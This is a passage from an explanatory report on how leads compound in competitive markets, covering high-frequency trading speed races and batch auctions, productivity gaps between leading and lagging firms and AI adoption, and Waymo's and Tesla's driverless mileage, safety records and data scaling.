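Share trading has become much cheaper since machines replaced people on trading floors, as defenders of high-frequency trading point out. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has been good for investors on the whole. But most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. The lower costs therefore support the case for automation much more than the case for the later spending on speed.

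Speed can help a market maker offer better prices, because it risks smaller losses if it can cancel stale offers in time. In the Swedish data, the fastest firms lost less to better-informed traders on offers they had posted. But the same speed lets a firm trade on other market makers' stale offers before they can cancel them. Slower market makers then widen their spreads to cover the losses, and ordinary investors pay more to trade.

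In the American data, the harm outweighed the benefit. When bad weather cut the microwave links, the price impact of trades in 100 exchange-traded funds fell by about 7 per cent, and spreads narrowed. (Price impact here is how far the price moves within 15 seconds against whoever took the other side of a trade.) Both also fell after microwave access became generally available, and this time trading volume rose. Bill Harts, who headed a lobby group for high-frequency traders, emphasised that market quality recovered once everyone could use the technology. That is a fair reading of the study, which tested the effect of unequal speed rather than speed itself. But it hardly defends the race, because firms pay for speed to be faster than their rivals.

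The cost to a single investor is small. Aquilina and colleagues put the profit from races at about 0.5 basis points of trading volume, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. Baron and colleagues found a similar amount in Sweden, where high-frequency traders' total revenue was between 1 and 4 kronor for every 100,000 kronor that other investors traded. A pension saver would never notice this, but a large fund might, because spreads are small too. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent.

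### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose to end the races by having exchanges run frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and carry out the trades at the single price where supply meets demand. In the worked example, orders from A, B and C would land in the same batch. Arriving first would gain them nothing, so they would have to outbid one another, which would push the price from $100.01 towards the $100.05 that the fund is worth. The market maker would then lose little even if it didn't cancel its quote. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which would happen one time in 10,000.

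Budish and colleagues also argued, in a letter to the American futures regulator, that batching would make markets less prone to small flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within moments.

A speed bump is a milder change that delays incoming orders by a fixed amount. If it delays every message equally, the fastest firm still wins, so the design has to let someone act during the delay. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, while its own computer updates the prices of certain standing orders without delay. Other designs slow down only the firms trying to take an offer, which gives the market maker time to cancel it.

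Neither idea has spread far. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, but IEX has attracted only a few per cent of American share trading. The Chicago Stock Exchange withdrew its own proposal in 2018. In 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by another exchange, Cboe EDGA, to delay only those taking offers, though the futures regulator had let ICE Futures introduce a delay for gold and silver contracts in 2019. In Europe, Cboe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second, but alongside its continuous order book. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading in 2020. By 2026 no large exchange appears to have switched from a continuous order book to frequent batch auctions.

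One reason may be that exchanges profit from the race. a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets* summarises research by Budish which found that exchanges make their money from data and fast connections rather than trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would lose some of that income.

American regulation may soon become less helpful to slow exchanges. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap its trade-through rule, as Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reported. The rule stops an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. This helps IEX because traders cannot easily ignore the exchange when it has the best price. Without the rule, they might choose not to use an exchange that delays orders.

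### What carries over to AI agents

The pressure to remove human approval probably carries over to other fields where the first to act takes everything. For example, companies that pay rewards for reporting software flaws usually pay only the first person to report each one. An agent that finds a flaw at midnight and waits until morning for permission to report it may get nothing, however useful the check would have been. Commanders may feel the same pressure in combat.

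Most of the work that companies give to AI agents doesn't pay this way. If a coding agent fixes 25 faults a week and a competitor's fixes 20, both companies benefit from their fixes. The gain depends on the size of the advantage, so a company that already leads still gains by improving. High-frequency trading is therefore a poor guide to how much a slight edge in AI is worth, but a better guide to what happens when suppliers sell the same edge to everybody, as the microwave operators did and sellers of AI agents do now.

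By 2012 trading signals between Chicago and New York already travelled at close to the speed of light, whereas nobody knows of a comparable limit just above today's AI agents. A leader in AI may therefore have much more room to pull away. It may also benefit from a kind of feedback that traders lacked, because a coding agent can work directly on its own successor, while a faster link to New York helped a firm build the next link only by earning money.

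## Leading and lagging firms after digital technology spread

Unlike high-frequency traders, who compete for prizes that only the fastest can win, most firms compete on price and quality. Since the 1990s, nearly all of these firms have been able to buy computers, business software and internet access, but the most productive ones still pulled further ahead of the rest. Economists disagree about how much of the widening gap the technology caused.

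### Measuring a firm's productivity

The simplest measure is labour productivity, which is value added per worker. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it spends on materials and services from other firms. A steelmaker with 100 employees, £16 million in sales and £6 million in purchases has a labour productivity of £100,000. It could raise this just by buying more machines, so economists also calculate total factor productivity.

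Company accounts record revenue, not tonnes of steel. If the steelmaker raises its prices by 5 per cent and keeps its customers, its measured labour productivity rises to £108,000, even though it makes no more steel. Economists therefore try to estimate each firm's mark-up, the ratio of its price to the cost of making one more unit, and to remove the effect of changes in mark-ups.

Productivity diverges when the proportional gap widens between an industry's most productive firms, called frontier firms, and the rest. The gap is between groups, and the firms in each group change over time. Similarly, the gap between an Olympic champion and the average runner could grow at every Games even if a different runner won each time.

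### The best firms and the rest

*The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2016), an OECD study, measured this gap in 24 countries. It used the accounts of firms with more than 20 employees, excluding farming and finance. It defined the frontier as the top 5 per cent of firms in each industry, pooled across all 24 countries, which was typically about 80 companies. By 2013, these frontier firms were three to four times as productive as the others.

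| Labour productivity, 2001–2013 | Frontier, growth per year | Other firms, growth per year | Total widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% | about 30% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% | about 46% |

About three quarters of the growth in the productivity gap between leading and lagging firms took place by 2007, before the financial crisis slowed both groups. Higher mark-ups at leading firms explain less than a third of the gap's growth in services and apparently none of it in manufacturing.

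Andrews and colleagues also estimated how much faster a firm grows when it is further behind, which corresponds to the catch-up rate in the gap equation. Their estimate fell by almost 30 per cent between the late 1990s and the last years of their data. Such a fall can widen a gap without any feedback. In the worked example for that equation, the lead without feedback settles at 22 per cent if followers close 25 per cent of the gap each year, and at 33 per cent if they close 17.5 per cent. The lead seems to be compounding as it rises from 22 to 33 per cent, but it then stops growing.

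The least productive firms have kept catching up. *Last but Not Least* (Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) studied laggards, defined as the bottom 40 per cent of firms by productivity, in 13 countries from 1995 to 2014. Laggards' productivity grew faster on average than that of more productive firms, as Nelson and Phelps would have predicted, because laggards had more to copy. The gap can still widen because a firm that catches up leaves the bottom 40 per cent and a weaker newcomer may take its place. The OECD's version of the study, *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants*, adds that younger laggards catch up faster than older ones.

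Laggards caught up more slowly in industries that rely heavily on digital technology and skilled staff. The difference was greater in countries where many workers' education doesn't match their jobs, and where small firms pay much higher interest than large ones. Berlingieri and colleagues compared industries and did not observe which firms had adopted which tools, so they cannot show that the technology itself held laggards back. But one would expect this pattern if firms can easily buy software but struggle to use it well.

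### Superstar firms

A leading firm can also win customers without getting any better if buyers become more sensitive to price. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, suggest that this has happened, partly because the internet lets buyers compare offers. Suppose one firm is 10 per cent cheaper than another. If each 1 per cent difference in price shifts relative sales by about 3 per cent, the cheaper firm sells 37 per cent more units. If it shifts them by about 10 per cent, the cheaper firm sells nearly three times as many units as its rival with the same cost advantage.

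Autor and colleagues wanted to explain why workers' share of national income had fallen. In their model a firm's labour share is

α_L ÷ m

where α_L is the weight of labour in production and m is the mark-up. Efficient firms tend to be large and to have high mark-ups, so a smaller part of their value added goes to wages. Suppose such a firm pays out 50 per cent in wages, while its competitors pay 70 per cent. If it grows from 30 to 60 per cent of the industry, the industry's labour share falls from 64 to 58 per cent, though no firm has changed its own. In American census data since 1982, most of the decline did come from shifts between firms, and it was largest in the industries where sales had become most concentrated.

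Size can then make a firm more efficient. Suppose a logistics system costs a retailer £10 million a year and cuts its other costs by 2 per cent. A retailer with other costs of £500 million only breaks even. One with £1 billion saves a net 1 per cent, and one with £2 billion saves 1.5 per cent. Autor and colleagues give the example of Walmart, which had stock-management systems that smaller competitors probably could not have afforded. This is true compounding, because growth lowers costs and lower costs bring more growth. But the effect weakens as the firm grows, since the net saving in this example can never exceed 2 per cent.

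### Slower copying, weaker competition and missing investment

Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, attribute the trends mainly to slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to followers. They used a model in which firms in the same industry innovate to get ahead of each other, and compared this cause with others, which a Becker Friedman Institute summary lists as corporate taxes, research subsidies and the cost of entering a market. To support their explanation, they show that patents have become concentrated in the firms that already hold the most, which suggests that market leaders use them to prevent copying.

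Less copying may also slow the leaders. Akcigit and Ates (2020) argue that a leader with no close competitor has less reason to innovate, so the gap can widen while every firm improves more slowly. The problem has probably persisted. In *The Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness*, OECD chief economist Scarpetta (2026) lists slowing diffusion of technology among the causes of weak productivity growth.

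If superstar firms win because they are better, productivity should grow quickly in the industries they take over. It should grow slowly where gaps between firms are widening if followers have stopped learning. There is evidence for both. Autor and colleagues found faster productivity growth in industries that were becoming more concentrated. Andrews and colleagues found that where the productivity gap between frontier firms and the rest had widened by about 35 per cent, the industry's overall productivity was about 3.5 per cent lower. Both findings can be true because concentrated sales and unequal productivity are different things, but together they make it hard to call the divergence simply good or bad.

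Weaker competition could explain why poor performers survive. Autor and colleagues doubt that lax American antitrust enforcement is the main cause, because Europe shows similar trends even though its authorities have been tougher on large firms. Rules that protect existing firms may matter more. Andrews and colleagues found that productivity diverged most in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition. They calculate that if governments had opened retail and professional services as much as telecommunications, the productivity gap might have grown up to 50 per cent less. That calculation assumes the lack of reform caused the divergence, which a correlation cannot establish.

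Some of the gap may also reflect investment that isn't counted as capital. Accountants count machines as capital but treat most spending on training, brands and reorganisation as a running cost. If leading firms spend more on these, economists will attribute the extra output to higher productivity. The advantage is still real, but a competitor with enough money and patience could match it by making the same investments.

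### The productivity J-curve

Suppose a firm with 100 employees buys new software and assigns ten of them to clean up its data, redesign procedures and train their colleagues. For two years the firm has the same payroll but fewer people serving customers, so its measured productivity falls by about 10 per cent. In the third year the ten return to their usual work, and the firm produces 15 per cent more than it did before buying the software. Economists call this path a productivity J-curve, because on a graph it dips and then rises above its starting point. The firm makes up for its lost output during the fourth year.

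Part of the dip is a measurement error, because official figures don't count clean data and trained staff as output, even though they are valuable products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) corrected for this and found that total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures, according to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026).

The cost of preparation can make gains unequal even when every firm has access to the same technology. Suppose two firms can each raise output by 5 per cent with the same AI system after spending £2 million on organising their data. A firm with £100 million in value added gains £5 million a year and recovers the cost in about five months. A firm with £5 million gains £250,000 a year and needs eight years, by which time the system will be obsolete. The small firm may sensibly decide not to start. A firm that organised its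 data years ago for another reason benefits at once, whatever its size.

How long an early firm stays ahead depends on whether firms must prepare again for each new generation of AI. If clean data and trained staff serve every later generation, slower firms only have to prepare once and eventually catch up. But they may always be one generation behind if each one requires another reorganisation.

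In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a J-curve in productivity at American factories. They combined Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021 with nearly a decade of performance data. A plant that scored one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use initially had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity. They also report a loss of 44 per cent, but only for plants whose decision to adopt depended on having AI skills on site, and they don't consider it typical.

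Much of the damage occurred in older plants, and about half of it was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well. Plants that used more AI also accumulated half-finished goods, which suggests that the dip reflected a real disruption to production and not just an accounting illusion. Later, among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. These gains are probably somewhat exaggerated because they leave out plants that closed, and they come from AI that predates today's language-model agents.

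### Which firms adopt AI

Firms that use AI are more productive than firms that don't, but many of them were already ahead. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) analysed official surveys from 15 OECD countries between 2017 and 2023. Large firms were on average 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar small firms. AI users' productivity advantage ranged from 7.7 per cent in France to 31 per cent in Belgium. After Calvino and colleagues accounted for differences in skills and earlier digital technology, a statistically significant advantage remained in only two of ten countries.

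AI may still have had an effect in the other eight that was too small for a survey to detect. Some firms may also have hired computer specialists because of AI, in which case adjusting for specialists removes part of AI's effect.

Adopters of newer AI tools had a head start too. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, compared listed American companies with and without ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to large organisations. The median adopter had $2.3 billion in revenue in 2024, against $210 million for the median non-adopter. Adopters had also invested more per employee in research and organisation by 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. (OpenAI employed or paid all the researchers, and some of the "non-adopters" probably used a competitor's AI.)

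Larger adopters used the product less per employee than smaller ones, so adopting first doesn't necessarily mean using AI most. Companies that had adopted it by June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026. A survey that only records whether a firm uses AI doesn't measure how much the firm uses it.

American factories only partly fit the pattern of stronger firms adopting technology first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that 22.8 per cent of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021, and that large plants with structured management and cloud computing were more likely to use it. But plants with higher labour productivity in 2019 were less likely to use AI by 2021, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms* (2026). More productive plants may have had less reason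 to risk disruption.

So far, few firms have noticed much benefit from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, 89 per cent of executives reported that it had had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and those at larger and better-paying firms expected more. If they are right, AI will somewhat widen the productivity gap between leading and lagging firms. However, these executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and they may not have foreseen what autonomous agents could do.

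### Weaker and stronger performers

Some studies of individual workers suggest that AI could narrow gaps instead. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff who began using an AI assistant that suggested replies. The staff resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced staff gained the most, while the best staff became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant had learned from past conversations, so it probably passed the best workers' methods on to everyone else.

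*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues) reports the reverse from an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some received advice from an AI mentor and others received a standard business guide. On average the mentor made no difference, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse.

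The difference may be due to how much judgement each job required. Support staff received a suggested answer to a specific question, whereas the Kenyan business owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Handing work to an autonomous agent seems closer to what the business owners did, because somebody has to choose the task and judge the result. If so, well-managed firms will gain most from autonomy, at least until agents become good at choosing tasks and judging results themselves.

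Even an assistant that mainly helps weak workers can widen the gap between firms. If a leading firm adopts it first, its weakest staff improve and the firm moves further ahead. The gap narrows only when lagging firms adopt it too.

### Technology or selection

A rough comparison suggests that AI itself explains half or less of the productivity difference between firms that use it and firms that don't. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 4 per cent gain among European firms mentioned earlier, matched those firms with similar American ones to separate the effect of AI from the qualities of the firms that choose it. If AI raised productivity by 4 per cent everywhere, it would account for about half of the advantage that AI users had in France in the 15-country study, and about an eighth of the advantage in Belgium. The rest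 would come from selection and from the skills and equipment that tend to accompany AI. The two studies cover different firms and years, so these shares are only indicative.

Selection and technology also reinforce each other, because AI added most to firms that already had an advantage. Aldasoro and colleagues found gains mostly in medium and large firms, and firms had to invest in software, data or training to get the full benefit.

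There is no comparable estimate for the divergence from 2001 to 2013, which happened too early for modern AI to have caused it. Digital technology probably contributed, since the gap widened most in computing and communications services. But firms almost everywhere could buy the same computers, and the gap widened less where governments had opened markets to competition. The most likely explanation is that computers made skills and good organisation more valuable, and that firms without these strengths were slow to acquire them.

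A firm can stay ahead for years, but there is little sign that individual firms' leads compounded. In services, 33 per cent of the firms at the frontier in 2001–03 had been there two years earlier. A decade later the figure was 43 per cent, so leading firms had become harder to displace, but most were still recent arrivals. Some of the turnover is probably noise, because one good year can lift a firm into the top 5 per cent.

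## Driverless taxi fleets and the value of accumulated miles

A driverless taxi company can build on a lead more directly than most firms, because its cars record every trip and its engineers can use the recordings to improve the driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is the largest such company in America. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Removing the driver saves a wage on every trip. If experience also makes each mile cheaper and safer than the last, competitors might never catch a fleet that started early.

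### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright showed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time total production doubled. The general pattern, known as Wright's law or the experience curve, is

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b measures how fast costs fall. The learning rate is the percentage saved at each doubling. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth $51 and the thousandth about $11. Each further fifth takes twice as much output as the one before.

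Suppose two taxi fleets are on this curve, and the leader has driven 200 million miles to the follower's 100 million. The leader's cost per mile is then 80 per cent of the follower's. The table shows three ways the next three years could go.

| | Leader's total miles | Follower's total miles | Leader's cost as a share of follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 million | 100 million | 80% |
| Both totals double every year | 1,600 million | 800 million | 80% |
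| Both add 100 million a year | 500 million | 400 million | 93% |
| Leader's triples, follower's doubles | 5,400 million | 800 million | 54% |

Two fleets that grow at the same rate both get cheaper to run, but the ratio between their costs stays the same. The leader's relative advantage grows only if its share of new miles is larger than its share of all the miles driven so far, which here means more than two thirds. So the lead compounds only if lower costs or a better safety record also bring the leader more riders. In the gap equation, that extra business is the feedback f.

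Wright's law may also exaggerate the value of experience. Output usually grows steadily over time, so it is hard to tell whether costs fall because of practice or because suppliers keep improving their parts, which a follower can also buy.

### From miles to permits and riders

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the loop from the company's side. Automated tools search the recordings for poor or unusual driving, label those recordings and add them to the training data. Engineers then test the new software in simulation and put it through a safety review. If the software crashes less, regulators may open more roads to it, and the additional riders produce more recordings.

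Large fleets have an advantage at the first step because serious crashes are rare. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 5 million miles. By the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*. At that rate, they cover 5 million miles in about eight days, while a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week needs almost a year.

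Miles also provide evidence of safety, but once a fleet has enough to show that it is safer than human drivers, more miles hardly strengthen the case. If a fleet drives about 14 million miles without a serious crash, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that it has fewer of them than human drivers, who would have had about three over that distance. For crashes with any reported injury, less than a million miles would be enough. Deaths, however, are so rare that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to report a separate result for them.

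The later steps depend less on mileage. A regulator can withdraw a permit after one bad crash, even if the company has a long safety record, and a company that opens a new district may find few riders there.

### Waymo's record as its mileage grew

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage every quarter.

| Data up to | Total driverless miles | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127 million | |
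| December 2025 | 170.7 million | about 44 million |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | about 50 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | about 51 million |

Total miles took about eight months to double from their September 2025 level. At 51 million miles a quarter, doubling again would take about 16 months, so any gains from experience would come half as fast.

If experience made the cars safer, their crash rate should have fallen as they accumulated miles. Waymo earlier reported on its safety page that its cars had been in 34 crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle over 71.1 million miles. By June 2026 the count was about 80 in 271.3 million miles. The rate therefore fell from 0.48 per million miles in the earlier period to 0.23 afterwards, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance. Moving into easier cities doesn't explain it either, because the rates in Waymo's five reported areas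 all lie between 0.23 and 0.32. The cars' advantage over human drivers in the same places also grew, from 71 per cent fewer of these crashes to 82 per cent fewer. Waymo sometimes revises its methods, which could account for a little of the change.

The improvement seems to have levelled off since. The March and June 2026 releases both report 82 per cent fewer airbag crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had. These are lifetime totals covering every version of the software, so they change slowly. If Waymo had halved its rate of injury crashes in the spring of 2026, the overall reduction would have risen only from 82 to 84 per cent. Subtracting the March totals from the June ones shows that the cars had roughly 28 injury crashes that spring, about 83 per cent fewer than people would have had. This is not a clear improvement, though three months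 is a short test.

Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes, compared with human drivers, has risen slightly. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported a more than tenfold reduction, and the next two releases reported 94 and then 95 per cent. But each of those two percentages implies only three serious crashes by Waymo's cars in total. The figure rose by a point because human drivers would have had about eight more serious crashes that spring, while Waymo's cars had none.

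Waymo's record in Atlanta suggests that driving experience carries over to new cities. In their first 5.4 million driverless miles there, its cars had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as good a result as in most of the cities where Waymo has operated longer. A company with a long record elsewhere may therefore start ahead of a local company that is new to driverless taxis.

The size of these reductions depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65 per cent fewer in Los Angeles. Its own crash rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo's researchers weight the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They also correct for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without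 that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Both choices are reasonable, and the airbag comparison is just as favourable to Waymo without a correction for unreported crashes. All these figures exclude freeways.

CleanTechnica would prefer a comparison with newer cars, which have better safety features. An insurance study that Waymo cites comes close to that comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than recent models driven by people.

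The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than people and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is almost exactly the same as Waymo's own, but the results for individual cities differ more. IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco, where Waymo's data show the largest injury reduction, and a 4 per cent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS counted minor crashes that Waymo's headline figures leave out, which may explain some of the difference.

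IIHS could not do the same for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Nobody outside those companies can tell whether their cars get safer with experience.

### What a supervised mile is worth

Tesla has far more driving data than Waymo, but that has not put it far ahead in driverless taxis. Its customers use Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes while they watch the road. According to Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026), their total passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, the amount that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said was needed for safe unsupervised driving. By late April they were adding about 29 million miles a day, enough to match Waymo's lifetime total every nine or ten days.

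Yet Tesla's taxis had driven only 380,000 miles without a supervisor by July, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. That was about a sixth of the 2.4 million paid miles reported in Juurikas (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*. The lack of notable incidents is weak evidence of safety, since average drivers in Waymo's cities would have had about 0.08 serious crashes over 380,000 miles. In October Tesla postponed unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the second quarter of 2027, when it will be available only inside Tesla's taxi zones, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*.

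Tesla's mileage is growing quickly from this small base. Tesla reached a million unsupervised miles in early September, six weeks after the July figure (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Waymo drove at least 24 million miles in those six weeks, so its lead in miles grew. But the ratio of Waymo's miles to Tesla's, which is what matters on an experience curve, fell from about 700 to 1 to about 300 to 1. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" taxi miles but didn't make clear whether these included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

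Waymo argues that there is no substitute for driverless miles. Suppose a car drifts towards a cyclist and the supervising driver brakes. The recording shows that the driver was worried, but nobody can know whether the software would have braked half a second later. Human supervisors may also resolve awkward situations without noticing, for example by waving another driver through.

Waymo has an interest in this argument, but its own research partly undercuts it. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo's models on 5.6 million miles that professional safety drivers had driven by hand. The models improved steadily with scale, without any autonomous miles. The researchers also trained models only on the movements of other road users that the cars had observed, and ten of these observed miles were worth two or three miles of the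 safety drivers' own driving. Human driving therefore seems to work well for teaching a model to drive. Driverless miles are harder to replace as proof that the car can cope alone, which regulators and riders need.

A third use of simulated miles is to rehearse events too rare or dangerous to wait for on real roads. Waymo has run tens of billions of miles in simulation. Simulations are more useful when the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, so that if the car swerves, the virtual driver behind it brakes. In a replayed recording, the other vehicles would not respond. But simulated drivers are themselves models, and if they yield more readily than real drivers, the test is too easy.

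Tesla's data may still be useful despite the company's difficulties. Its cars rely on cameras alone, whereas Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The same 10 billion miles might have been more valuable with better sensors.

### Cruise and the Chinese operators

Cruise, the taxi company owned by General Motors, had driven about 5 million driverless miles by the autumn of 2023, compared with about 7 million for Waymo. That October, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

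A difference of 2 million miles cannot explain such different outcomes. Cruise's loop stopped when it lost its permits over one crash and how the company handled it. Waymo's share of American driverless miles then grew because a rival had gone, whether or not Waymo's data had won it any customers.

Chinese companies have built up comparable experience in a separate market. Baidu's taxi service, Apollo Go, reported about 140 million driverless kilometres (87 million miles) by November 2025, when Waymo had just over 127 million miles. Apollo Go was providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week. Pony.ai, a smaller Chinese company, had fewer than 1,000 taxis at the time but said that its newest model was breaking even in Guangzhou. American restrictions on Chinese car software largely keep these companies out of Waymo's cities, so Waymo's lead at home takes no riders from them.

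The amount of data collected therefore predicts success poorly across these companies. Driverless mileage predicts it better, but partly because only a company whose cars already work can accumulate 100 million driverless miles.

### Diminishing returns to driving data

Experiments on driving models suggest that more data brings smaller and smaller gains unless something else improves too. At the chipmaker NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple camera-based model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured how far the model's predicted position, three seconds ahead, was from where the human driver actually went. They estimate the extra driving needed to improve on the largest dataset as follows:

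| Further reduction in error | Extra hours of driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |

On the fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7 per cent. But a larger model matched the small model's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, 63 per cent less than the small one needed. A company with less data can therefore make up some of the difference with more computing power and better design.

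The models did worse when they had to drive in a simulator. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre. A model that only imitates good drivers has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, so small errors build up.

Baniodeh and colleagues had far more data, 447,000 hours, and their results were more encouraging. Prediction error fell according to

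L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

where C is computing power, b is negative and L∞ is a floor that no amount of computing removes. Failures in simulated driving fell in a similar way. The floor may mean that traffic is partly unpredictable, or only that the data were too limited and repetitive. For a given amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data for its size. To use ten times the computing power efficiently, a company would need about 2.8 times as much driving data. Waymo could easily supply it, since its fleet drives as far as the whole training set in about ten days.

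The choice of data may matter more than the amount. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each type of driving data would improve a model and added the most useful types first. This method beat the alternatives with up to 80 per cent less data. It helps small fleets do more with the data they have, but a large fleet still has more rare events to choose from.

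Diminishing returns also depend on the type of model. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a planner that predicts a single best path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while a diffusion planner, which generates possible paths by gradually refining random noise, kept improving at a steady rate up to the largest dataset. A new design can therefore make old data valuable again, including data held by a company that is behind the leader.

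### Cars, remote staff and empty seats

Even with better software, a taxi fleet needs more cars to carry more passengers. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates that Waymo had more than 3,600 cars in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, over half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. In August, Waymo opened its new van, the Ojai, to all riders in those two cities and Phoenix (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Each car also needs a nearby depot for charging and cleaning, so Waymo needs depots in every city it serves.

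A company can offer driverless taxis across a large area with very few cars. By March 2026 Tesla had expanded its Austin zone to about 245 square miles, 12 times its original size, but Electrek (2026) estimated from sightings that only four to eight cars were running there without a safety monitor.

Waymo's cars still stop for help from remote staff in situations they can't handle alone. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses data from California's regulator that show 161,824 such stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. If the rate stays flat, Waymo will need twice as much remote help to drive twice as far, and this part of its costs will not follow an experience curve.

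Demand has lately held Waymo back more than regulation has. California approved its expansion across 18 counties in August 2026, but in the third quarter Waymo drove 18 per cent more miles in the state than in the second and gave 3 per cent fewer rides. The share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41 to 48 per cent. Some of this may be temporary, because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and was preparing to serve new areas. September was its busiest month ever in California.

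Miles driven without passengers produce data but no fares. If every mile costs the same to drive, the rise in empty driving made each passenger mile about 13 per cent more expensive. If the cost per mile falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of lifetime mileage, Waymo would have to add 46 per cent to its lifetime mileage to offset that increase.

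## Coding agents in software companies: how much of the gain gets through

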